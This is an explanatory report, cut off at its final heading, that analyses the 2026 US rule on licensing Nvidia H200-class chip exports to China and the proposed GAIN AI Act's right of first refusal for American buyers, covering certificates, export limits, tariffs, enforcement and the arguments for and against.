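To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, but weaker chips such as the older H100 also qualify.

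According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this to exclude designs made only for export. But the condition appears only in the summary and the introductory explanation, not in the paragraph that lists the certificates. The omission makes little difference for an export-only chip, which the 50% limit would block anyway because it has no American sales. It could matter for a chip that went on sale in America after January 2026.

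Finally, the chips must leave from the United States and go to an end user in China or Macau. Nvidia would still face a presumption of denial if it wanted to ship H200s straight from Taiwan to Shanghai or sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. A separate BIS rule of November 2026 covers Chinese companies that use chips in foreign data centres (The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026).

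### From application to shipment

For an exporter with chips made in Taiwan, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The exporter counts its American shipments, gathers evidence about supply and collects security information from the Chinese buyer.
2. It applies through BIS's online system and attaches the certificates, or commits to supply them before export.
3. BIS and other agencies decide whether to approve the licence.
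4. The exporter brings the chips into the United States, pays a 25% tariff on them and has an independent laboratory test them.
5. It sends BIS the laboratory's confirmation and ships the chips.

The second step lets BIS grant a licence before it has seen the certificates. An exporter that can't certify at all may still apply, but its application again faces the presumption of denial. The administration can also change the policy or approve exports above the 50% limit. For that reason, CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, treats the rule as a statement of current policy rather than a hard constraint.

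### The supply certificates

The exporter has to provide four things about supply:

- **Units shipped.** It gives the number of chips of this model that it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. It also lists the chip's specifications and explains any changes since launch.
- **No delay.** It certifies, with supporting data, that there is enough supply to avoid delaying any existing or new American order for any of its "advanced-node integrated circuits", allowing for normal lead times.
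- **No diversion.** It certifies that making the exported chips will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users.
- **The 50% limit.** It supplies evidence that the computing power exported to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American users have received in the same model.

These certificates protect only orders for chips to be used in the United States. If an American cloud company orders chips for a data centre in Malaysia, a Chinese order could delay them without breaking the rule. IFP thinks chips abroad might still count if they serve users in the United States remotely. CNAS pointed out that customers in allied countries get no protection.

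### How the 50% limit works

The limit is measured in total TPP. Suppose a vendor has shipped 800,000 H200s for American use since launch. At 15,832 each, those chips have a combined TPP of about 12.67 billion. Half of that is 6.33 billion, the combined TPP of 400,000 H200s. Because the exported chips are the same model, the TPP per chip cancels out and the vendor can count chips instead.

The count starts when the model first shipped to American customers and runs to the date of the application. An older model can therefore have a high limit even if Americans have almost stopped buying it. The following figures are invented:

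| Year after launch | Shipped for American use that year | American total since launch | Limit on total exports to China and Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Second | 250,000 | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Third | 50,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 |

If the vendor has exported nothing to China before the end of the third year, it can then send 400,000 chips there, eight times as many as American customers took that year. With a new model, by contrast, the vendor could export only 5,000 chips after the first 10,000 American shipments.

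The H200 is an older model of this kind. According to IFP, recorded sales of the H100 and H200 together peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The American total can still grow, but slowly, because buyers have moved to newer chips.

Nvidia doesn't publish H200 sales by country, so outsiders can only estimate the limit. IFP put it at about 787,500 chips and CNAS at 850,000. Both assumed that roughly half of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025 were H200s. The estimates differ mainly because IFP and CNAS assumed different shares of those H200s were in America. IFP used 75%, the American share of the world's AI computing power. CNAS used 85%, the American share outside China, which seems the better choice because Nvidia could not normally sell H200s to China before the rule. IFP thought the limit for the H200 and MI325X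 together could reach about a million chips if sales were higher than the data captured.

The rule is less clear about which exports count towards the limit. Covington (2026) describes the limit as covering chips exported "under the license". If the limit is 400,000 and a vendor applies for two licences for 300,000 chips each, both pass if BIS looks at each licence separately, and 600,000 chips go to China, but the second fails if BIS adds them together. Adding them together fits the text better, since the certificate covers the aggregate exported to China or Macau and BIS's explanation refers to aggregate shipments of the product. Looking at each licence separately would let an exporter avoid the limit by splitting its orders.

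### Security, testing and the 25% tariff

The other certificates concern what happens to the chips in China. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no blacklisted company will have access to them, including over the internet. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers, and must identify remote users from China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, further conditions apply to the AI models its customers train. The laboratory that tests each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale.

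CNAS doubted that Chinese cloud companies would report their customers truthfully if their government didn't want them to. Checks after delivery also seem to have been weak. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told members of Congress in December 2026 that he knew of no such checks on the H200s shipped by then. Meeks's account appears in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*.

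The Chinese buyers may have influenced the safeguards. In early 2026 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a congressional summary of Teter's testimony that The Straits Times reported. Nobody has established whether the department adopted any of the edits.

The tariff comes from a proclamation that President Trump issued on 14 January 2026. It adds 25% to the cost of importing certain advanced chips, but exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, so it mostly falls on chips that pass through the United States on their way elsewhere. The BIS rule requires testing in the United States and covers only exports from there, so a vendor has to import Taiwanese-made H200s before it can use the rule to export them.

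This roundabout route gave the government a way to collect the 25% share of revenue from H200 sales to China that Trump had announced in December 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* noted that the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging fees for licence applications. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. A tariff on imports avoids both problems, at least in theory. According to Meeks, Teter said he had warned that there was no lawful way to simply hand over company profits, and that the administration then devised the tariff as a workaround.

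The tariff may help American buyers more than the certificates do. Chinese customers reportedly agreed to pay about $27,000 for an H200. If customs officials value the chip at that price, the tariff is $6,750 and the vendor keeps $20,250. The vendor would then earn more by selling to an American who offers $21,000, even if nobody checks the certificate. This advantage disappears if the Chinese buyer agrees to cover the tariff.

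The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in approving exports. The government would collect $2.7 billion on 400,000 chips at that price. Actual receipts are probably far lower, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the October quarter and then stopped shipping them, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reported.

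### What counts as a delay

The no-delay certificate covers "any" of the exporter's advanced-node products. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, takes this to mean the applicant's own products, so Nvidia would not have to certify that AMD's customers face no delay. The category is still broad, because under the export regulations, according to IFP, it includes logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or finer. That covers gaming cards and server processors as well as AI chips. Read literally, the rule would prevent Nvidia from certifying an H200 sale that made an American wait longer for a gaming card.

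Some lawyers describe a narrower duty than the rule's wording does. Covington's summary mentions only American orders for the product that the vendor wants to export. ArentFox Schiff's mentions existing orders but not new ones. These may just be loose paraphrases, but the difference matters. Suppose Americans have ordered no H200s but are waiting for 500,000 Blackwell chips. Under Covington's version, the vendor can certify easily because no American customer is waiting for H200s. Under the actual wording, it must also show that exporting H200s won't delay any Blackwell orders.

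"Normal lead times" is just as ambiguous, because BIS did not define it. A lead time is the wait between order and delivery. Suppose a vendor took 12 weeks to deliver before the shortage and takes 40 weeks now, and a Chinese order pushes an American customer back to week 44. The customer's order is four weeks late if 40 weeks is normal, but 32 weeks late if 12 weeks is normal, and 28 of those weeks have nothing to do with the Chinese order. The vendor could also start quoting 44 weeks to everyone and claim that it delivers on time.

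IFP suggested that BIS compare current lead times with those of the past 24 months. The comparison would reveal a sudden change in the vendor's quotes, but it wouldn't establish what a normal lead time is, because chips were also scarce for much of that period.

BIS's explanation of the rule also differs from the regulatory text. In the explanation, the exporter certifies that the export would not cause a delay, which is a prediction. Under the regulatory text, the exporter certifies that supplies are sufficient such that exports "will not be filled if doing so would result in any delay". This looks more like a promise to hold the chips back if American customers need them. A vendor that can't predict its supply six months ahead could still make that promise honestly, as long as it had some procedure for stopping a shipment.

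### What counts as diverted capacity

Deciding whether an export diverts capacity requires knowing what the foundry would have made otherwise. The exporter can say how it would use the wafers it has booked, but it can't know what TSMC would do with that capacity if the exporter gave it up. Apple, AMD or a Chinese phone company might take it, and only some of those outcomes would help American users.

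The word "foundry" is also a problem because it may not cover memory makers. A foundry, such as TSMC, makes chips to other firms' designs. Memory makers use their own designs, so an exporter could argue that using up scarce memory diverts no foundry capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), uses the broader phrase "global semiconductor production capacity", but a press release doesn't change the regulation. The no-delay certificate deals with memory better, because if the H200s use memory stacks that the vendor needs for an American Blackwell order, that order will be late whatever the foundry does.

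IFP and CSIS, another Washington think tank, disagree about whether the H200 competes with newer chips for production capacity. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argued that Nvidia cannot practically shift production between the H200 and Vera Rubin because they use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory. IFP replied to this kind of argument by citing TSMC's statement that its production lines for the two share most of their tools.

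IFP has the better case. Howell compared the H200 only with Vera Rubin, but the certificate also covers chips made on a similar process, such as Blackwell. He wrote that Nvidia was prioritising capacity for its newer designs, which is hard to explain if the old and new designs don't compete for capacity. Still, converting a production line takes time, so a small batch of H200s might not reduce the number of Rubin chips American customers get that year.

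### Whether a sold-out vendor can certify truthfully

Nvidia can probably certify that exporting chips it has already made will not delay American orders. It reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwell chips. Holding back those H200s would not get Blackwell customers their chips any sooner. IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting existing stock at current prices would deprive American customers of chips.

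New sales of H200s in America had collapsed, but cloud companies were renting out the ones they already owned for about $4.00 an hour at the end of 2025, up from $3.20 a year earlier. Americans evidently wanted to use H200s, even if few wanted to buy them. Companies with limited space and electricity may have preferred to wait for a faster chip.

IFP would apply a tougher test to chips in stock. It would find a diversion if even one American customer would buy at the price offered to China but couldn't get that price. American online prices were around $30,000 to $34,000, so some customers might well have bought at $27,000, though large buyers may already pay less than that. The test makes economic sense, but it goes beyond the rule, which protects existing and new orders and so doesn't cover customers who would have ordered only at a discount they weren't offered.

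The certification is much harder to make truthfully for new production. IFP reported that Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s between early January and early March 2026, during the shortage. TSMC's chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. CNAS thought the certification requirement seemed "impossible to credibly meet" in these conditions, and IFP concluded that the new H200s had probably taken capacity from American customers.

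Morgan Lewis suggested that an exporter might support such a certificate by, for example, scheduling American orders first or using spare capacity for exports. In 2026 there was hardly any spare capacity, though the advice would be sensible in a normal market. A vendor might still find an unusual case, such as parts that fit only the older chip, but it would have to prove it.

### How a certificate can go wrong

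An exporter can certify honestly and still end up with a false certificate. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 H200s in stock and no American orders for them. It certifies in March and receives a licence for all 100,000 in May. In June, an American university orders 2,000. The vendor must now keep 2,000 back unless it can fill the order on time some other way. If the sales team ships all 100,000 to China because the licence allows it, the university has to wait and the vendor has broken the promise it made in the certificate.

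A different problem arises if the vendor exports its old stock and then makes another 100,000 H200s to refill the warehouse, because the replacements use new capacity even though the original sale did not. An exporter could present each sale to China as a sale from stock while the factory kept making replacements. BIS would have to look at production plans to notice this.

The 50% count can also go wrong because of where customers install their chips. Suppose the vendor reports 800,000 American shipments and exports 400,000 chips. BIS later finds that American cloud companies put 100,000 of the 800,000 in data centres abroad, which billing addresses would not have revealed. The American total falls to 700,000 and the limit to 350,000, so the vendor has exported 50,000 too many.

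### What BIS can check

Under the rule, BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certificates by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It did not say what supporting data would be enough, particularly for American customers who have not ordered yet, as Mortlock and colleagues noted. IFP drew up questions that BIS could ask, and Morgan Lewis advised exporters which records to keep. Together with the rule itself, they suggest roughly the following checks:

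| Certificate | Evidence that would test it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| American shipments | Delivery and installation records | Vendors, server makers and cloud companies |
| No delay | Order dates, promised and actual delivery dates, prices, recent enquiries | Vendors and their American customers |
| No diversion | Production forecasts, capacity bookings, plans to convert production lines | Vendors, TSMC and the memory makers |
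| 50% limit | Exports of the model under every licence | Vendors and BIS |

The third row is the weakest. An exporter can ask TSMC for a written assurance, but TSMC needs to keep Nvidia satisfied and may not want to reveal other clients' plans. The rule doesn't oblige TSMC or the memory makers to answer BIS's questions. IFP proposed that BIS ask them directly whether other American customers would take the capacity. IFP also thought missing information might count against approval, which would give exporters a reason to get answers.

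BIS may struggle to do this work. Experienced staff have left over the past two years, causing bottlenecks, according to people interviewed for Bloomberg's *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*, published in The Straits Times. A BIS spokesperson disputed their wider account of mismanagement. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that two of them said he had sometimes ordered approval over other departments' objections. These accounts are anonymous and don't specify whether the objections concerned American supply or security. But staff under pressure to approve quickly are unlikely to spend weeks reconstructing TSMC's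 production schedule.

In March 2026, after prosecutors indicted people in a case involving the server maker Super Micro, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter that BIS could no longer base licences on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick*, 2026). The supply certificates rely on the same kind of assurance, except where BIS checks the claims itself.

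### What a false certificate costs

The January rule sets no penalties of its own. The Export Control Reform Act already makes it unlawful to give the Commerce Department a false or misleading certification, or to conceal a material fact, in connection with an export. The maximum civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a shipment of 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, worth $270 million in total, the fine could reach $540 million.

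BIS can also revoke the licence and bar the company from exporting. For a chipmaker with customers around the world, an export ban could cost far more than the fine, though it is hard to imagine the government imposing one on Nvidia. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations and go up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

The export regulations treat the statements in a certificate as continuing in effect, so the exporter must tell BIS promptly if an important fact changes after filing. In the university example, the vendor would have to reconsider its certificate when the new order arrived, even though everything in it was true in March.

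ArentFox Schiff called this "certification risk" and expected licences to go to exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply". The risk varies by certificate, and the vaguest promises, which matter most to American customers, are the hardest to enforce. If a vendor overstates its American shipments, investigators can compare the figure with delivery records. If it certifies that it won't divert capacity, investigators must show what TSMC would have made instead, and the vendor can answer that it relied on a reasonable forecast. A vendor accused of delaying an order can dispute which lead time was normal.

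## Offering chips to American buyers first: the GAIN AI Act

Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter assures the government that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025, would instead have required a vendor planning to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company to offer them to American buyers first. The vendor would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for similar chips. The Senate passed a version in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December.

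Several texts share the title GAIN AI Act, and people who argued about the bill were not always describing the same one. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the fullest version, the U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on 6 November 2025.

### Which sales the Banks bill covered

The Banks bill applies to chips for data centres, and to products that contain them. A chip qualifies if it falls under the main export classifications for AI chips, if it is functionally equivalent to one that does, or if it meets any of these thresholds:

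- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, bandwidth to other chips of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two combined.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The bandwidth threshold covers chips that calculate fairly slowly but exchange data quickly. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) noted that an early draft covered one such chip, Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market. The H200 also qualifies easily.

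Unlike the January rule, the Banks bill has no performance ceiling. A vendor that wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China would go through the same procedure, and BIS could still refuse the licence on security grounds. The bill does not cover chips that a company designs and makes only for its own use. It is unclear whether Google's TPUs would qualify, since Google supplies some of them to other companies.

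The procedure covers any buyer that is located in a country of concern or has its headquarters or ultimate parent company there. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore would therefore count. The countries of concern are those on two existing American lists, which include China, plus Hong Kong and Macau. They number about two dozen, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025).

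### From public notice to licence

A sale to one of these buyers would go through the following steps:

1. The vendor gives public notice that American buyers may ask about chips it would otherwise sell to the foreign buyer.
2. It waits at least 15 business days for them to ask and to request a purchase.
3. It gives preference to any American buyer that requests some or all of the chips and takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of the request.
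4. It applies to BIS for a licence to export whatever is left, and certifies that it has followed these steps and meets three conditions on backlog, future supply and pricing.
5. BIS must deny the licence if the certificate is missing. If the certificate is there, BIS reviews the application and may still refuse it.

Under the Banks bill, BIS "shall deny the license" if the certificate is missing, with no exceptions. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* described this penalty as a presumption of denial, which would leave room for exceptions. The January rule does allow exceptions, because the administration can waive it.

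The bill doesn't define a material step. Signing a contract or paying a deposit would presumably count, but BIS would have had to define the term in regulations within 90 days of enactment, after asking for public comments. BIS would also have had limited discretion over how much the notice must reveal, because the bill does not require a vendor to publish sensitive information such as customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. American buyers might therefore have had to contact the vendor to learn what the chips cost.

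The three conditions in the fourth step are stricter than they first appear.

The vendor must have no current backlog of American requests for the chip, or for a comparable one that relies on a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply. A request counts if it is a purchase order, an enforceable contract or another normal commercial document that gives a quantity, price and delivery time. It becomes part of a backlog when the vendor has not filled it, or won't be able to, within "commercially standard" lead times. This is more precise than the January rule, which doesn't define a documented order, but the lead times are just as ambiguous.

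**The next 12 months.** The vendor must have no reasonable basis to foresee that the export will cause such a backlog, or reduce critical production capacity for American buyers, during the following year. BIS would judge this by what the vendor knew, including what it had told investors. If a chief executive says on an earnings call that everything is sold out, the certificate could be hard to sign. Huang said something close to this in 2025, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, though Nvidia later explained that he was talking partly about cloud rentals.

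The vendor must not give foreign buyers better prices or terms for the chip than it gives Americans. This rule covers all foreign buyers, not only those in countries of concern. Under a literal reading, giving a German customer a discount that Americans don't get could stop the vendor from exporting the same chip to China.

Unlike the January rule, the Banks bill protects American buyers wherever they plan to install the chips, so an American cloud company's late order for a data centre in Malaysia would count as backlog.

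### An example with 10,000 chips

Suppose the Banks bill had become law and BIS had issued its regulations. In the spring of 2026, a vendor wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, and one American firm wants 4,000 of them.

| Date | Event | Held for the American firm | Left for the Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The vendor publishes its notice | 0 | 10,000 |
| 16 March | The American firm requests 4,000 chips | 4,000 | 6,000 |
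| 23 March | The 15 business days for requests end | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 April | The firm signs a contract and pays a deposit | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 6 April | The firm's own deadline for material steps | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The American firm gets its 4,000 chips, and the vendor may apply for a licence to export the other 6,000. If the firm had done nothing by 6 April, it would have lost its preference and the vendor could have sought a licence for all 10,000. A buyer that made its request on 23 March, the last possible day, would have until 13 April to act. The vendor might therefore wait six weeks to learn how many chips it could export, and BIS would begin its review only after that.

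The backlog condition could still block the export of all 6,000 chips. Suppose an American start-up ordered 500 H200s in October for delivery in February and has not received them. The vendor can't certify that it has no backlog, so BIS must refuse a licence for all 6,000. In this case the vendor can easily fix the problem by sending the start-up 500 chips from the lot and applying to export the other 5,500.

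If the start-up ordered Blackwell chips, the vendor could not fill the order by sending H200s. The vendor could argue that the two products are not comparable, but BIS would have good grounds to disagree because they share memory and production tools. If BIS did disagree, the vendor would have to fill its American Blackwell orders before exporting any H200s.

The right of first refusal changes who gets the chips only when the vendor has no late American orders but some American buyer would take the chips if it knew about them. In a severe shortage, the right hardly matters, because the backlog condition stops the export whether or not anyone answers the notice. When chips are plentiful, nobody answers. In the conditions of 2026, the bill would have worked more like a temporary ban on exports to China than like the chance for Americans to buy first that supporters tended to describe.

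### Choosing between American buyers

If two American firms each asked for 7,000 of the 10,000 chips, the vendor would decide how to divide them. The Banks bill denies BIS and every other federal official the power to "allocate, prioritize, or otherwise select" one American buyer over another. The vendor could serve the firm that asked first, split the chips between them, or favour the customer it expected to spend more later.

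This limits what the bill could do for small companies. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said it would keep small businesses and start-ups from having to wait behind Chinese technology giants. But they could still have to wait behind large American buyers such as Microsoft. The early Senate text, which Banks and Warren offered in September, would have helped small companies a little more, through two provisions that the November bill lacks. It required BIS to set up a portal where American buyers could see planned sales, and it let them combine small requests to match the full quantity on offer.

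A small buyer might also hesitate to use its right, because it would be taking chips from a sale the vendor wanted to make and would need the same vendor's goodwill for its next order.

### The exemption for data centres abroad

The Banks bill would also have loosened export controls for some American companies. BIS could designate a company as a "trusted United States person". That company could then send chips to its own data centres abroad without some of the licences it would otherwise need, if it kept ownership and control of the chips and the destination was not a country of concern.

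To qualify, a company would need security measures against theft and diversion, and an annual audit or attestation. No entity based mainly in a country of concern could own more than 10% of it. The company also could not install most of its computing power, measured in total TPP, outside the United States. If it had 600,000 H200s at home and 400,000 abroad, it could add 200,000 abroad before it had to expand at home. BIS would also have to include a preference for chips and components from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking.

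These conditions cover who owns the chips but not who rents them. A trusted company could apparently rent computing power in Malaysia to a Chinese client, unless BIS prevented it through its regulations or some other rule.

The exemption gave large cloud companies a reason to support the bill, regardless of where it put Chinese buyers in the queue. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured the clause because it would make their operations abroad easier.

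The Banks bill may also have contained a drafting error. A House draft of 29 October, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have lifted licence requirements under section 742.4 of the export regulations, which deals with national-security controls. On 31 October John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced the House bill, the U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It referred instead to section 742.6, which contains the main licence requirement for AI chips. The Banks bill followed on 6 November and went back to 742.4, so it might have left trusted companies still needing the licences they most wanted to avoid.

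### Whether the bill covered sales to allies

The bill that Banks and Warren submitted on 2 September 2025 would have required a licence for exports to most of the world, but it exempted three groups of countries that include Britain, Germany and Japan (Congressional Record, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025). The text doesn't support the claim by some early critics that European customers would have to wait behind Americans, or a Tom's Hardware report that September that vendors would have to offer chips to American buyers before selling to allies such as Britain.

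For destinations outside those groups, the early Senate text did not always require a right-of-first-refusal certificate with a licence. A vendor would have needed the certificate only for countries under a comprehensive American arms embargo and for "countries of concern", a term that then covered any country that, in the view of the Director of National Intelligence, hosted or intended to host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. A vendor selling to Malaysia would normally have needed a licence but would not have had to offer the chips to American buyers first. A friendly country could still have been listed because of a single foreign base, and vendors would have had trouble predicting which countries the intelligence agencies would name.

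Tom's Hardware also reported that the bill would prohibit exports of any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever the destination. The early Senate text mentions denying licences for such chips only in a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion. The confusion may have come partly from the number of drafts in circulation. The article listed a certificate about foreign companies undercutting American competitors, which does not appear in the Banks and Warren text.

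By November, both bills required licences only for buyers tied to the listed countries of concern. The versions differed in other ways too:

| | Early Senate text, 2 September | House bill, 31 October | Banks bill, 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a licence is needed | Everywhere except three groups of mostly friendly countries | Buyers tied to countries of concern | Buyers tied to countries of concern |
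| Where the certificate is needed | Embargoed countries and hosts of their bases | Every sale that needs a licence under the bill | Every sale that needs a licence under the bill |
| Time for American requests | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Price and quantity | The vendor publishes both | BIS decides what to disclose | BIS decides, but the vendor may keep prices confidential |
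| Terms for the American buyer | The published terms | The terms on offer | Not specified |
| Exemption for trusted companies | No | Yes | Yes |

The House Rules Committee's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), an early House version, closely matched the early Senate version but defined the covered chips more broadly.

The terms on which Americans may buy affect who pays for the rule. Suppose again that a Chinese company offers $35,000 for a chip and Americans normally pay $30,000. Under the House bill, an American buyer would get preference only if it accepted the terms on offer, so a vendor that offered the chip at $35,000 would lose nothing by selling at home. The Banks bill doesn't settle the price. If BIS let American buyers insist on $30,000, the vendor would lose $5,000 on every chip it sold to them instead of to the Chinese company. The House wording therefore suits policymakers who want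 to keep chips in the country but aren't also trying to make them cheap.

### Objections and replies

The sharpest disagreement was over whether Americans were short of chips. Howell, the trade lawyer who doubted that the H200 competes with newer chips for capacity, said in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that there was no shortage. He quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. The analyst Paul Triolo argued that long waits are normal for advanced processors, and that heavy demand for renting chips doesn't show that Nvidia can't make more.

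Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, replied that since 2022 Nvidia had always had many more willing customers than chips, so any sale to China meant fewer chips for another customer. Nvidia insisted that H20 sales did not affect its other products, but Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the distinction made little sense because Nvidia could use the same components and factories for Blackwell chips. Transformer reported both sides in autumn 2025. The shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity in 2026 support Allen and McGrail's argument.

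Brookings agreed that American companies faced a shortage, but thought it was mostly of electricity. It quoted Microsoft's finance chief, who said in October 2025 that the company had lacked space and power more than processors. Amazon's chief executive gave a similar answer the same week, though he expected chips to become the bottleneck at some point. The right of first refusal still works during a power shortage, since a company with nowhere to plug in more chips won't ask for them. The backlog condition works less well because, if a customer's building is late, its order may stay open past the usual delivery time, and the bill doesn't make clear whether that counts against the vendor.

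Howell warned that licensing paperwork could slow deliveries to Americans as well as foreigners. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that Huawei would fill purchase orders while American companies filled out forms. The worry about American customers is weak for the November bills, because a vendor needs no export licence to ship within the United States. A Chinese buyer, however, would wait up to six weeks before BIS started reviewing the application. The objection about delay was stronger against the early Senate text, which would have required licences for sales to many countries that posed no particular threat.

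**Orders to block a rival.** An American cloud company could request chips just to keep them from a Chinese competitor. Both November bills would have discouraged this by withdrawing preference from buyers that didn't take material steps in time. BIS would also have written rules letting a vendor export the chips if a request was not made in good faith. To block 4,000 chips, a company would have to buy them, for about $108 million at $27,000 each. That would deter a company with no use for them, but not one that wanted more chips anyway.

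In the Banks bill, the good-faith rule applies to requests under the right of first refusal, but not expressly to the purchase orders that make up a backlog. Because the bill doesn't require the vendor to have accepted an order, a rival could send one at an unrealistically low price, wait for the delivery time to pass and argue that the vendor now had a backlog. BIS could probably have closed this gap in its guidance, but it would be better for the bill to count only orders that the vendor accepted or had no commercial reason to refuse.

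**Uncertainty for foreign buyers.** Brookings argued that a Chinese company would bargain knowing that an American buyer could take the chips at the last moment. It also argued that public notices would push down prices and help foreign competitors undercut American vendors. The first point is right, but supporters would probably accept this uncertainty as a consequence of putting Americans first. The second applies to the early Senate text, which required vendors to publish the price and quantity of each sale. It applies much less to the Banks bill, which lets vendors keep prices and contract terms private.

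Brookings also feared that officials would judge a vendor's forecasts in hindsight. The 12-month condition offers some protection, because it depends on what the vendor could reasonably foresee from the information it had. The condition on current backlog has no such protection. If a fault at TSMC makes an American order late, the vendor has a backlog even though it did nothing wrong.

Sacks and Howell thought that cutting off Chinese customers would send them to Huawei, cost American firms revenue and eventually help Huawei compete in other countries. During a shortage, the loss of revenue is small because Americans will buy the chips. If supply caught up, a vendor could clear its backlog and apply to export again, but Chinese customers might not come back if they had rewritten their software for domestic chips in the meantime. Nobody could measure that risk in 2025, and Beijing was already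 telling its companies not to buy some of Nvidia's products, which would push them towards Huawei with or without the bill.

Howell and Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) also objected that the bill applied to weaker chips such as the H20, which the government had been willing to let China buy. If such chips are safe to export, holding them back helps American buyers but does little for security. Supporters mostly didn't deny this. Some said openly that they wanted to protect American market interests, and others thought more computing power at home was itself a security benefit.

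Some officials considered the law unnecessary because the Commerce Department could already impose such conditions, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. The January 2026 rule confirmed that the department had this power. But the department can also waive conditions it sets itself, whereas the bill would have required BIS to refuse an export license if the condition was not met.

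### Who supported and opposed it

The bill drew support from both parties. *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, says that besides Warren, the original sponsors of the Banks bill included Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, campaigned for it. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, ARI spokesman Chris MacKenzie pointed to the B30A, a chip Nvidia was developing for China that would be more powerful than the H100.

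AI companies said little in public at first. MacKenzie, who was campaigning for the bill, told Transformer that they were afraid of Nvidia because it could move a critic "to the back of the line", but he gave no example of Nvidia doing this. Huang has said that Nvidia fills orders first come, first served, which would rule this out. But customers can't inspect the queue, so fear alone might keep them quiet.

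By mid-November Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic were backing the bill, while Meta and Google had taken no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). All three supporters stood to gain, because they use enormous numbers of chips and the new exemption would have made it easier to run them abroad. Anthropic was also freer to oppose Nvidia because it relies heavily on chips from Amazon and Google. Brookings criticised the bill even though Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors.

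Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association led the opposition. Nvidia said its sales abroad did not deprive American customers of anything, and compared the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, the system of country quotas that the administration had abandoned that May. The White House also opposed the measure. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported in late September that Sacks had urged Republican senators to remove it. President Trump, however, had still not taken a public position as of mid-November.

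### How the bill passed the Senate and then disappeared

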